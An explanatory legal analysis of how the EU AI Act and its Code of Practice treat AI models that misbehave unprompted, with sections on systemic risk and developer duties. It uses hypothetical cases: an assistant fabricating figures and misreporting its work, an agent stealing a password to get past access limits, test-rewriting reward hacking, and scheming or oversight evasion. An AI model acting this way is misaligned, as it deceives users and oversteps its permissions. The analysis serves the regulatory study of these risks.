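# Does the EU AI Act cover AI models that misbehave on their own?

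## What counts as a model's own misbehaviour, and how does the AI Act sort risks?

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages through August 2028. It covers companies that sell or supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and organisations that use AI there. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed some of its duties and added others through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

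The Act borrows its approach from product safety law, in which a manufacturer decides what a product is for and then has to make it safe for that purpose. This suits tools that do only what people make them do. But AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with access to files, email or the web, sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for. The Act sorts risks mostly by what people use AI for, so it is hard to tell from the text whether it covers such cases.

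### Misuse and misbehaviour

Misuse means that harm occurs because a person uses an AI system for a harmful end. For example, a man might ask a chatbot to write a text message in the style of his neighbour's bank, send it to her, and use the password she types in to empty her account.

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI assistant to match the month's receipts against her bank statement. Three receipts are missing, so the assistant invents figures to make the totals agree and reports that the books are in order. This is an example of model misbehaviour, which is harmful conduct by a model that neither its developer nor its user intended or asked for.

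A model's own misbehaviour can start with a human request. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to put last year's sales figures into a spreadsheet. The figures are on a server the agent has no permission to enter, so it finds a colleague's password in an old email, logs in and delivers the spreadsheet. This still counts as the agent's own misbehaviour, because the request was harmless and nobody meant the agent to steal a password. The incidents of 2026, in which models under test entered outside organisations' systems, are similar. If the worker had written "get the figures by any means", she would bear part of the blame. If a criminal had hidden the instruction to steal passwords in a web page that the agent read, the criminal, not the worker, would be misusing the agent.

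The EU's legislators recognised this distinction in Recital 110, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, which lists both "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *Governing General Purpose AI*, published by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung before the Act was adopted, draws much the same distinction. It separates misuse by malicious people from risks of unreliability, which arise because nobody can yet ensure that models behave as intended. The paper reserves the term "systemic risks" for matters such as the concentration of economic power in a few companies, whereas the Act uses it as a legal term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

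The binding articles are less balanced than the recital. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amended Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but has no equivalent term for harmful conduct that starts with the model. The closest term is "malfunctioning", in the definition of a serious incident. It fits awkwardly because the agent that stole a password to finish its spreadsheet was, in one sense, doing its task very well. However, the definition of an AI system covers systems that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives", so a system is not excluded from the Act just because nobody wrote down the goal it pursues.

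### Four kinds of failure

Researchers have more precise names for what can go wrong inside the broad category of misbehaviour.

A model engages in deception when it causes people to hold false beliefs, for example about its own actions or abilities. The shop owner's assistant did this when it reported that her books were in order. This definition depends on the effect on people, so it applies whether or not a model can intend anything.

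A model is scheming if it secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. For example, a model might behave well in safety tests so that its developer will release it, then act on a different aim once it is in use. Honest mistakes and open disobedience do not count as scheming.

In goal misgeneralisation, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, one that resembled the intended goal during training. Suppose developers train a game-playing program on levels where a coin is always at the far right. The program may learn to run right instead of to fetch the coin, and the two behaviours look identical until someone moves the coin.

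Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success. For example, a coding model scored on whether its code passes tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the bug.

One event can fit several of these descriptions. A coding model that rewrites the tests and then reports that it has repaired the program has both hacked its reward and deceived its user. For a regulator, the descriptions differ in the evidence they require. Inspectors can compare a false report with the logs. To prove scheming, they would have to show what the model was pursuing, and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung noted that even developers did not yet understand the internal mechanisms that produce a model's outputs. Interpretability research has advanced since then, but nobody has a dependable test for hidden aims.

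### Two tracks

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. An AI system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that filters job applications.

For systems, the intended use mostly decides. The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels:

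- **Prohibited.** The Commission counts nine banned practices, among them harmful manipulation and deception, social scoring, and the untargeted scraping of facial images.
- **High-risk.** A system falls here if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and other EU law requires an outside body to check that product. It also falls here if its provider intends it for a use on the list in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing.
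- **Subject to transparency duties.** Chatbots must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and the makers of generative tools must mark the output as artificial.
- **The rest.** Most AI systems carry no extra duties.

A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Annex III classifies systems as high-risk by that purpose, not by how the model inside behaves. A credit-scoring tool is therefore high-risk even if it never misbehaves, while a general chatbot that often deceives its users is not, unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses. Behaviour does matter once a system is in the high-risk class. Recital 37 of the Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union, mentions "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Under the prohibition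 in the new Article 5(1a), a provider also may not market a system that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, even if it never intended the system to do so, where such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose models separately, and its rules depend more on a model's capability than on its use. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though the Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, writes in *General-purpose AI models* that providers must ensure "trustworthy and safe" models, but the duties for ordinary models are narrower and concern information and copyright.

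The Act's safety duties apply only to models that pose systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. According to the European Commission, a provider can ask it to lift the presumption if the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of these models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Commission says the most powerful models might, for example, "escape human control".

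Both tracks can apply to one product. If a developer builds its own model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot, the model also counts as being on the market. The model duties then apply "in addition to those for AI systems" (recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

### Who has duties, and who checks

Most duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its authority, except for private purposes. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The definition of deployer mentions only systems, so a model that isn't part of a system has no deployer.

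Two events trigger most of these duties, and Article 3 defines both:

- Placing on the market means first making a system or a general-purpose model available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge.
- Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or for the provider's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose.

The second definition leaves out models, a gap that matters for any model that never leaves the company that built it.

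The AI Office supervises the rules on AI models. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office means the European Commission, so the Office has no separate legal existence. National authorities supervise most AI systems. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products in use, and notifying authorities, which approve the bodies that certify products.

The Omnibus changed how the AI Office and national authorities divide the supervision of AI systems. Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises a system if its provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model inside it. The Office also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and products such as medical devices. So a model developer's own chatbot generally comes under the AI Office,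 while a recruitment tool that an unrelated firm builds on the same model comes under a national authority. Unrelated companies that use the chatbot at work also stay under national supervision.

### What binds and what only guides

Arguments about the Act often mix texts with very different legal force. The articles and annexes are binding, so companies must obey them and authorities can enforce them. They apply without national parliaments first having to convert them into national law.

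The phrase about "alignment with human intent" appears in recital 110. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties by themselves, so a provider can breach an article but not the recital.

Commission guidelines come next. They set out how the Commission understands the law, and companies take them seriously because the Commission also enforces the model rules, but the Court of Justice of the EU can disagree with them. Draft guidelines carry even less weight, and the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are still a draft. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission closed its consultation on them in July 2026 but had not yet adopted a final version. Under the draft, a restriction in the terms of use will not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the marketing promotes high-risk uses.

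The July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it with input from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, found it adequate. Providers have the same duties under the Act whether or not they sign the Code, but signatories can use it to show compliance, while others must show it in another way.

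According to Recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity, which is the legal assumption that whoever follows a text also complies with the law. Official European technical standards can give that presumption. Under the amended Article 56(6), the Commission also can no longer approve a code by a formal legal act. It now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

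### What applies from when

The Omnibus did not change when the model duties start, but it postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Summaries from before July 2026 therefore often give the wrong dates for those requirements. The current dates follow from the amended Article 113, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, and from the transitional rule in Article 111.

| Applies from | Rules | Legal basis |
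|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions | Article 113(a) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the model duties, including fines; transparency duties | Article 113, general date |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI output by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Articles 113(a) and 111(4) |
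| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems on the Annex III list | Article 113(c)(i) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | Article 113(c)(ii) |

The legislators explained in recital 40 of the Omnibus that they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. They set fixed start dates instead of making the start depend on when the standards are ready, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. A high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

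For more than a year, then, a recruitment tool that deceives its users will not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The rules for the model inside it already apply, and they include safety duties if the model poses systemic risk.

The Act never uses the word "scheming" and does not treat a model's misbehaviour as a category of its own, so coverage of any failure depends on which legal category it falls into, if any. In the case of the agent that stole a password, the provider may have had to assess the danger in advance as a systemic risk if the model is among the most advanced. If the break-in seriously harmed someone's property, it may be a serious incident. If the provider sold the agent for recruitment, the high-risk requirements may one day apply. It is also possible that none of these categories fits.

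## Does the legal definition of systemic risk include a model that acts against its developers' intentions?

The definition probably includes a model that acts against its developers' intentions, if the model is among the most advanced and the harm could spread widely. The binding definition, in Article 3(65), does not mention misalignment, which is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers or users intend. Nor does it require a person to have caused the harm. Recital 110 refers to alignment explicitly, but it is not binding, so the answer depends largely on whether the article's wording is broad enough to cover misalignment.

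### The definition, element by element

*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the full definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many users or because they have actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to their customers.

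High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The word "specific" causes most of the trouble. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to read it:

- The kind of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude misalignment almost entirely, because older models misbehaved too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research on AI risks, gives the example of an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user, which nobody had intended.
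- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in weaker ones.
- The risk must come from something the most advanced models can do, even if weaker models can do it as well. Since writing text would then count, almost any falsehood a model produces could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would like a broader definition, but they conclude that current law requires a comparison of risk levels. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so risk is a matter of degree. Article 51 also ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough.

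This comparison gives different results for scheming and ordinary fabrication. A scheming model has to work out what its developers want to see, keep a different aim and hide the evidence, and a more capable model should be better at all of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback processes. But weak models make things up too, perhaps more often, so ordinary fabrication, such as the three receipts invented by the shop owner's assistant, probably fails the test. According to Hacker and colleagues, a risk that is roughly the same in weak and advanced models does not count as systemic, however high it is.

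The definition's reference to the Union market could limit systemic risk to economic harm. The Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, supports that reading. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader one, in which fundamental rights are part of the market because EU law establishes the market and protects those rights within it. The choice of reading matters a lot for discrimination, and it would matter for a model that quietly slanted its answers about an election. It matters less for most misaligned models, since a model that breaks into company servers or falsifies accounts does economic damage anyway.

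The negative effects only have to be reasonably foreseeable, so a provider can't escape the definition by showing that it didn't intend them. After the incidents of 2026, it would be hard to argue that nobody could foresee a model entering someone else's systems during a test.

The definition requires that the risk can spread along the value chain, and misalignment fits this requirement rather well. If a model learns a wrong goal in training, every copy of it has that goal, and so does every product built on it. Hacker and colleagues describe the same pattern for bias, where one model's errors turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation. A model that copied itself onto strangers' computers fits less clearly, because it would spread widely but not through the companies that build products on it. But the definition requires only that the risk can spread along the value chain, and if the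 provider also sells the model to other companies, the same tendency could appear in their products.

### How a model comes under the rules

How a model tends to behave has almost no effect on whether the Act's safety duties apply to it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it has them above a threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

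For such a decision the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, summarises them:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computing power used for training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- the model's autonomy and its ability to take on new tasks;
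- its reach, for example whether it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The Act does not explain how to weigh these factors against each other. Recital 111 adds another factor, the tools a model has access to.

None of the criteria concerns whether a model is honest or stays within its instructions. The most closely related are autonomy and access to tools, because a model that works for hours with access to email and servers can do more damage when it goes wrong. The European Commission writes in its published answers about AI agents that these factors "can be decisive" for designation, though it calls its views on agents preliminary.

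As a result, a perfectly obedient model trained with 10^26 operations normally has to meet the safety duties, and a scheming model trained with 10^24 normally does not. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model with near-perfect safeguards may pose no systemic risk, and that classification should therefore require both advanced capabilities and a risk that meets Article 3(65). If they are right, a model's behaviour would affect its classification. But under Article 51, a model "shall be classified" if it meets "any" of the conditions, and having advanced capabilities is one of them.

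This dispute matters less for models already classified as having systemic risk. Their providers have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and whether they have to look for misalignment depends on the meaning of Article 3(65).

### Recital 110 and the Bletchley Declaration

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the examples of systemic risk at the start of Recital 110, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes. Under the recital, systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" these examples, which describe the damage without specifying who or what caused it.

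The recital also lists factors that influence the risk, including a model's reliability, its level of autonomy and its access to tools. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified as needing attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that can control physical systems.

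The phrase about control and alignment is the closest the Act comes to describing model misbehaviour. It clearly covers a model that acts against its developers' intentions, but it doesn't specify whose intent counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that, depending on the context, misalignment can mean a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

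The wording almost certainly comes from outside the EU. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. According to Carey, the negotiators turned to such models only after the release of ChatGPT and added the concept of systemic risk late in the drafting. On 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU met at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), warns of risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human ...". Recital 110 contains the identical phrase. The EU's negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act about five weeks after the summit.

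The second match is in a binding article, Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities in nearly the same words as the Declaration's phrase "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The most likely explanation is that the drafters worked from the Declaration, although we can't tell from the matches who proposed the wording. The clause about models that copy themselves closely follows the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, which the G7 countries agreed in October 2023, and has no equivalent in the Declaration.

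The legislators slightly weakened the Declaration's wording in the recital. The governments at Bletchley themselves stated that substantial risks may arise from issues of control, whereas the recital attributes the concern to "international approaches". A provider could argue that the legislators were only noting what others had said. I don't think a court would give this argument much weight, because the whole recital is there to explain what systemic risk means.

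### What a recital can and cannot do

A provider might object that misalignment appears only in a recital, and that recitals aren't binding. The European Court of Justice explained the limits of recitals in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2005). A German company had received a refund for exporting cheese. The customs office wanted the money back because the cheese was meant for processing, and a recital suggested that refunds were for products people eat directly. The Court held that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can use it to depart from the articles or to interpret them "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording". Cheese for processing could therefore still qualify for the refund.

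If Article 3(65) excluded misalignment, Recital 110 could not include it. But courts use recitals to choose between meanings that the wording allows. In *Ziolkowski* (2011), for example, the Court relied on recitals to establish the purpose of the EU's directive on the free movement of citizens. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal responsibility for advanced AI, similarly calls the AI Act's recitals "nonbinding but clarifying".

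Including misalignment is consistent with Article 3(65), which covers the clear cases even without the recital. If an advanced model, given a harmless task, broke into the networks of several power companies, the danger to public security would be the same as if a criminal had ordered the attack. To exclude this case, a court would have to add a condition that a person must have caused or wanted the harm. The legislators could have written such a condition, since their definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" refers to human behaviour, but they put nothing like it in Article 3(65). The recital helps most where the article is ambiguous, especially on the meaning of "specific".

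### A tendency rather than a capability

A harder objection is that misalignment is a propensity, something a model tends to do, while the definition requires a risk specific to capabilities, which are what a model is able to do. Recital 111 supports this objection by stating that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". A provider could argue that misalignment comes from faulty training, which can happen to a model at any level of capability.

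Much of the answer follows from Article 3(2) of the Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose two models are equally able to break into a hospital's network, but one does so unprompted in one task out of a thousand and the other in one out of ten million. If each break-in does the same damage, the first model carries ten thousand times the risk. Estimating the probability of harm therefore requires knowing a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

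Misuse also depends on more than capability. A model that can help design a biological weapon does no harm until someone wants one, yet hardly anyone would say the definition excludes this risk. If a criminal's intention can turn a capability into a systemic risk, it is difficult to see why a model's own tendency to misbehave could not do the same.

A model also needs certain capabilities to scheme. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "control-undermining capabilities" for the abilities a system would need to escape human control, and treats whether a system would use them as a separate question. The Code of Practice connects these abilities with the tendency to use them. Its definition of loss of control, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), includes misalignment and deception among the possible sources of that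 risk. Because the Code is voluntary, the definition is evidence of how its drafters understood the Act but is not legally binding.

Even with these replies, the definition doesn't cover every wrongly learned goal. The game-playing program that runs right instead of fetching the coin has a misaligned tendency but no dangerous abilities. An advanced model with the same kind of fault is more worrying because it keeps its skills while pursuing the wrong goal.

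### Does loss of control belong in the law?

Carey criticizes the Act for making uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by what the best models can do at the time, so nobody can know in advance which capabilities will count. Carey compares this with EU fishing rules that set mesh sizes for nets so that small fish could escape. Lawmakers had written a scientific assumption into those rules, but scientists later questioned whether catching the larger fish was wise, since it left a poorer genetic stock.

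Carey also objects that the Act leaves the Code, which AI companies helped to shape, to define much of what counts as systemic risk. He expects companies to favour risks they can measure by technical means. He was working from a draft of the Code. The final version names loss of control, so signatories know they have to assess it. But his objection still has support, because the clearest statement that misalignment counts as a systemic risk is in a voluntary document. A provider that has not signed has only the article and the recital to go by.

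Others doubt that loss of control is a real enough danger to regulate. In a comment on the Bletchley summit for the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, one expert argued that deepfakes and biased systems were more urgent than the distant prospect of artificial general intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 found that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

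Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of loss of control. The 2025 report describes AI systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Code's definition is milder and covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Someone can think the first scenario far-fetched and still accept that agents sometimes do things their developers can't reliably prevent. The incidents of 2026 are evidence for this milder claim, but they don't settle the argument about the extreme scenario.

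The complaint that loss of control has crowded out fundamental rights is stronger. Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights but not control, yet loss of control is one of the four risks that the Code specifically requires providers to assess, and large-scale discrimination is not. Hacker and colleagues note that providers can still consider fundamental rights under the Code's general process for identifying risks, but doubt that they will give them much attention. Before the Code existed, researchers could read the Act with different priorities. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, divided the risks mentioned in the Act into four categories, which included bias and discrimination but not loss of control.

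This is a good argument for adding discrimination to the list, but it doesn't justify removing loss of control, and Hacker and colleagues don't call for that.

### What falls outside

The largest gap is misbehaviour by models that are not among the most advanced. Carey reports that about 25 models had exceeded the threshold of 10^25 training operations as of 2025, while 63 had reached 10^24 by December 2024. A smaller model could still do serious harm if a company connected it to critical infrastructure. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which doesn't add to the training total. The Commission can adjust the threshold or designate a smaller model, but only if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a record of deceiving people is not enough by itself.

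Companies that build products on someone else's model are also mostly outside these rules. Carey calls this a blind spot, because the risk becomes real only when somebody puts the model into a working system. An agent's ability to steal a password depends partly on which files and accounts its operator lets it open, but the duty to assess systemic risk stays with the model's provider.

Finally, the harm may be too small. One shop's false accounts are not a systemic risk, though the rules for high-risk systems may cover some small-scale harm in regulated uses such as recruitment. A provider should still be careful about dismissing a minor incident. The agent that logged in with a colleague's password to finish a spreadsheet did little damage, but a tendency to bypass access restrictions could well be a systemic risk if the same model works in thousands of companies.

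## What must the developer of a frontier model do about deception and loss of control?

The developer must test for deception and loss of control, reduce these risks to a level it can justify, and secure the model against theft and escape. No binding rule sets a limit on how much deception is acceptable. These duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice.

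### Three binding duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* contains four duties. One concerns incident reports, which a later section covers. The other three apply whether or not anything has gone wrong:

- Under point (a), the provider must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
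- Under point (b), it must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources". The risks may come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- Under point (d), it must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

None of these points mentions deception, but point (b) covers systemic risks "including their sources". If loss of control is a systemic risk, a model's tendency to mislead its supervisors is an obvious possible source of it. A provider that tested only for dangerous abilities, and never checked whether the model reports honestly, would struggle to show that it had complied. But the article doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should hold back a release.

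### The Code's legal status

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns these duties into ten commitments. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code only until a harmonised European standard is available. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

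The chapter's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company could therefore complete every step and still breach Article 55(1)(b), for example if its idea of an acceptable risk were indefensible.

Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) ended formal approval. A lawyer might argue that no approved code exists. This probably makes little practical difference, because the same paragraph lets providers rely on any code "within the meaning of Article 56", without mentioning approval.

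The European Commission's regularly updated web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The page lists xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta was not on the list. It had announced before the first companies signed that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

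The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies the safety chapter affects. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A company that hasn't signed the Code would have to convince the European Commission that its own tests, risk assessment and security are adequate, and there is no set form for doing so. The Code is the obvious standard of comparison, so a company that never looked for loss of control would have to explain why. It can still sign later, since the Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

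### Four risks that every signatory must assess

Appendix 1 of the Code names four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** A model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier to design or obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control.** This covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
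- **Cyber offence.** A model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A signatory must treat these four risks as systemic, but it decides for itself whether any other risk is. It can conclude that its model poses very little risk of loss of control, but only after assessing that risk.

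Of the four risks, loss of control most clearly starts with the model itself, while the others mostly concern what people could do with a model. The Code lists misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among its possible causes. Deception is therefore a source of systemic risk, not a systemic risk itself. A chatbot that invents a book title has misled its user, but this is relevant to loss of control only if the same tendency could weaken people's control over the model.

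The first draft, from November 2024, already listed loss of control as a risk, and listed automated AI research and large-scale discrimination as separate risks. The final version treats AI systems that create or improve other AI systems as a possible cause of loss of control, and no longer includes discrimination on the compulsory list.

The drafters also cut the number of commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final chapter. The third draft contained no key performance indicators (measurable targets) and stated that none should be expected in the final version. It had stricter reporting commitments instead.

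### How the Code describes misbehaviour

A longer part of Appendix 1 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 "affordances" and other factors as possible sources of systemic risk. Affordances are features of a model's setting that affect what it can do, such as its access to tools or the amount of human oversight.

The Code names deception, resistance to modification and collusion more or less directly. Several entries together describe scheming and goal misgeneralisation, though the Code doesn't use those terms. The table shows the closest matches.

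| Type of failure | Relevant capabilities | Relevant propensities | Relevant affordances and other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | Using capabilities harmfully, "e.g. to manipulate or deceive" | Lack of transparency |
| Scheming | Long-term planning; knowing when it is under evaluation; evading oversight | Misalignment with human intent; a tendency to deceive | Little human oversight |
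| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning new tasks; operating autonomously | Misalignment with human intent | Access to tools |
| Resistance to modification | Evading oversight; changing its own software environment | "Harmful resistance to goal modification" | Access to computing power |
| Collusion | Using tools, including other AI systems | "Colluding" with other models or systems | Interactions with other AI models |

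The propensities also include "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have. This fits the agent that logged in with a colleague's password well. The agent was only carrying out its user's request, but an employee who did the same could face serious consequences.

The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. Its example is a model that detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately performs badly. The word "systematically" seems to exclude an isolated mistake, so a provider that finds false statements in its model's output should check whether they follow a pattern.

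These lists help providers identify risks. The Code doesn't require a separate test for every entry, but it does require evaluation methods that suit the model and the risk. A provider could hardly justify ignoring deception when assessing loss of control.

### An example, from framework to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code develops a model to carry out long office tasks. Before release, the company gives the model 1,000 test tasks and has it report to a human supervisor after each one. Thirty of the reports (3%) are false. In 22 of them, the model reports doing a check that it skipped, and in the other eight it conceals that it opened files outside its task.

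The company should already have a safety and security framework, a plan for managing systemic risk in all its models. The framework explains when the company will test, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it needs as models become more dangerous. It must also include an estimate of when a future model will reach the next level of risk. The company has to approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

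The company can still change the framework after seeing the 30 false reports, but it must record how and why it did so and send the new version to the AI Office. The Office could then see if the company had raised its limit for false reports from 2% to 4% the week after the test.

The company must next identify the risks. It has to include loss of control, so for that risk it only needs to work out how it might happen. In one scenario, thousands of businesses use the model, and it hides the same kinds of action from all of them. Their staff come to rely on its reports and stop noticing what it does. The company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as they are appropriate to the risk.

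It then analyses the risk. This involves:

- gathering outside information, such as research and reports of incidents with similar models;
- evaluating the model with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour;
- modelling how a false report could lead to serious harm;
- estimating the probability and severity of that harm;
- monitoring the model after release.

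At this stage, the company should check when the 30 false reports occurred. If most came after the model failed a task or broke a rule, the pattern looks systematic and worrying. If the model simply lost track of what it had done in very long tasks, the problem may be poor memory, which would still be a reliability fault but a less worrying one. The company should also allow for chance, because 30 cases in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 4%, even if real tasks are just like the test.

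Independent external evaluators normally have to test the model too. The company can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The next section discusses whether a model that behaves differently under test can fool evaluators.

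### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The Code leaves the company the most freedom in this decision. For loss of control, the company must define measurable "systemic risk tiers", or levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may also include propensities.

This choice could decide what happens to the office model. Suppose one company sets its tier at a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server and keep running there. The office model can't do this, so it stays below the tier however often it lies. Another company sets its tier at the ability to switch off monitoring software and a rate of false reports above 1% of runs. The office model reaches this tier if it can switch off the software. Both tiers appear to fit the wording of the Code.

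But the first company couldn't just ignore the false reports. Its decision has to take into account everything it learned in the analysis, and it must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It also needs a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that missed some of the model's abilities or safeguards that the model might get around. The size of that margin is again largely up to the company, but it has to be appropriate for the risk.

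A 3% rate of false reports therefore doesn't stop the release by itself. If the company concludes that the risk is unacceptable or soon will be, it must hold the model back, restrict access to it or, if it is already on the market, withdraw it as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The rule covers further development and use of the model as well as its sale.

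The company makes this decision itself, and the Code doesn't require it to wait for the AI Office's permission. To keep the decision away from people with a commercial interest in it, the Code calls for at least one senior manager who is not responsible for research or product development to support and monitor the risk work, although a company can use other arrangements if they are appropriate.

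### Reducing the risk

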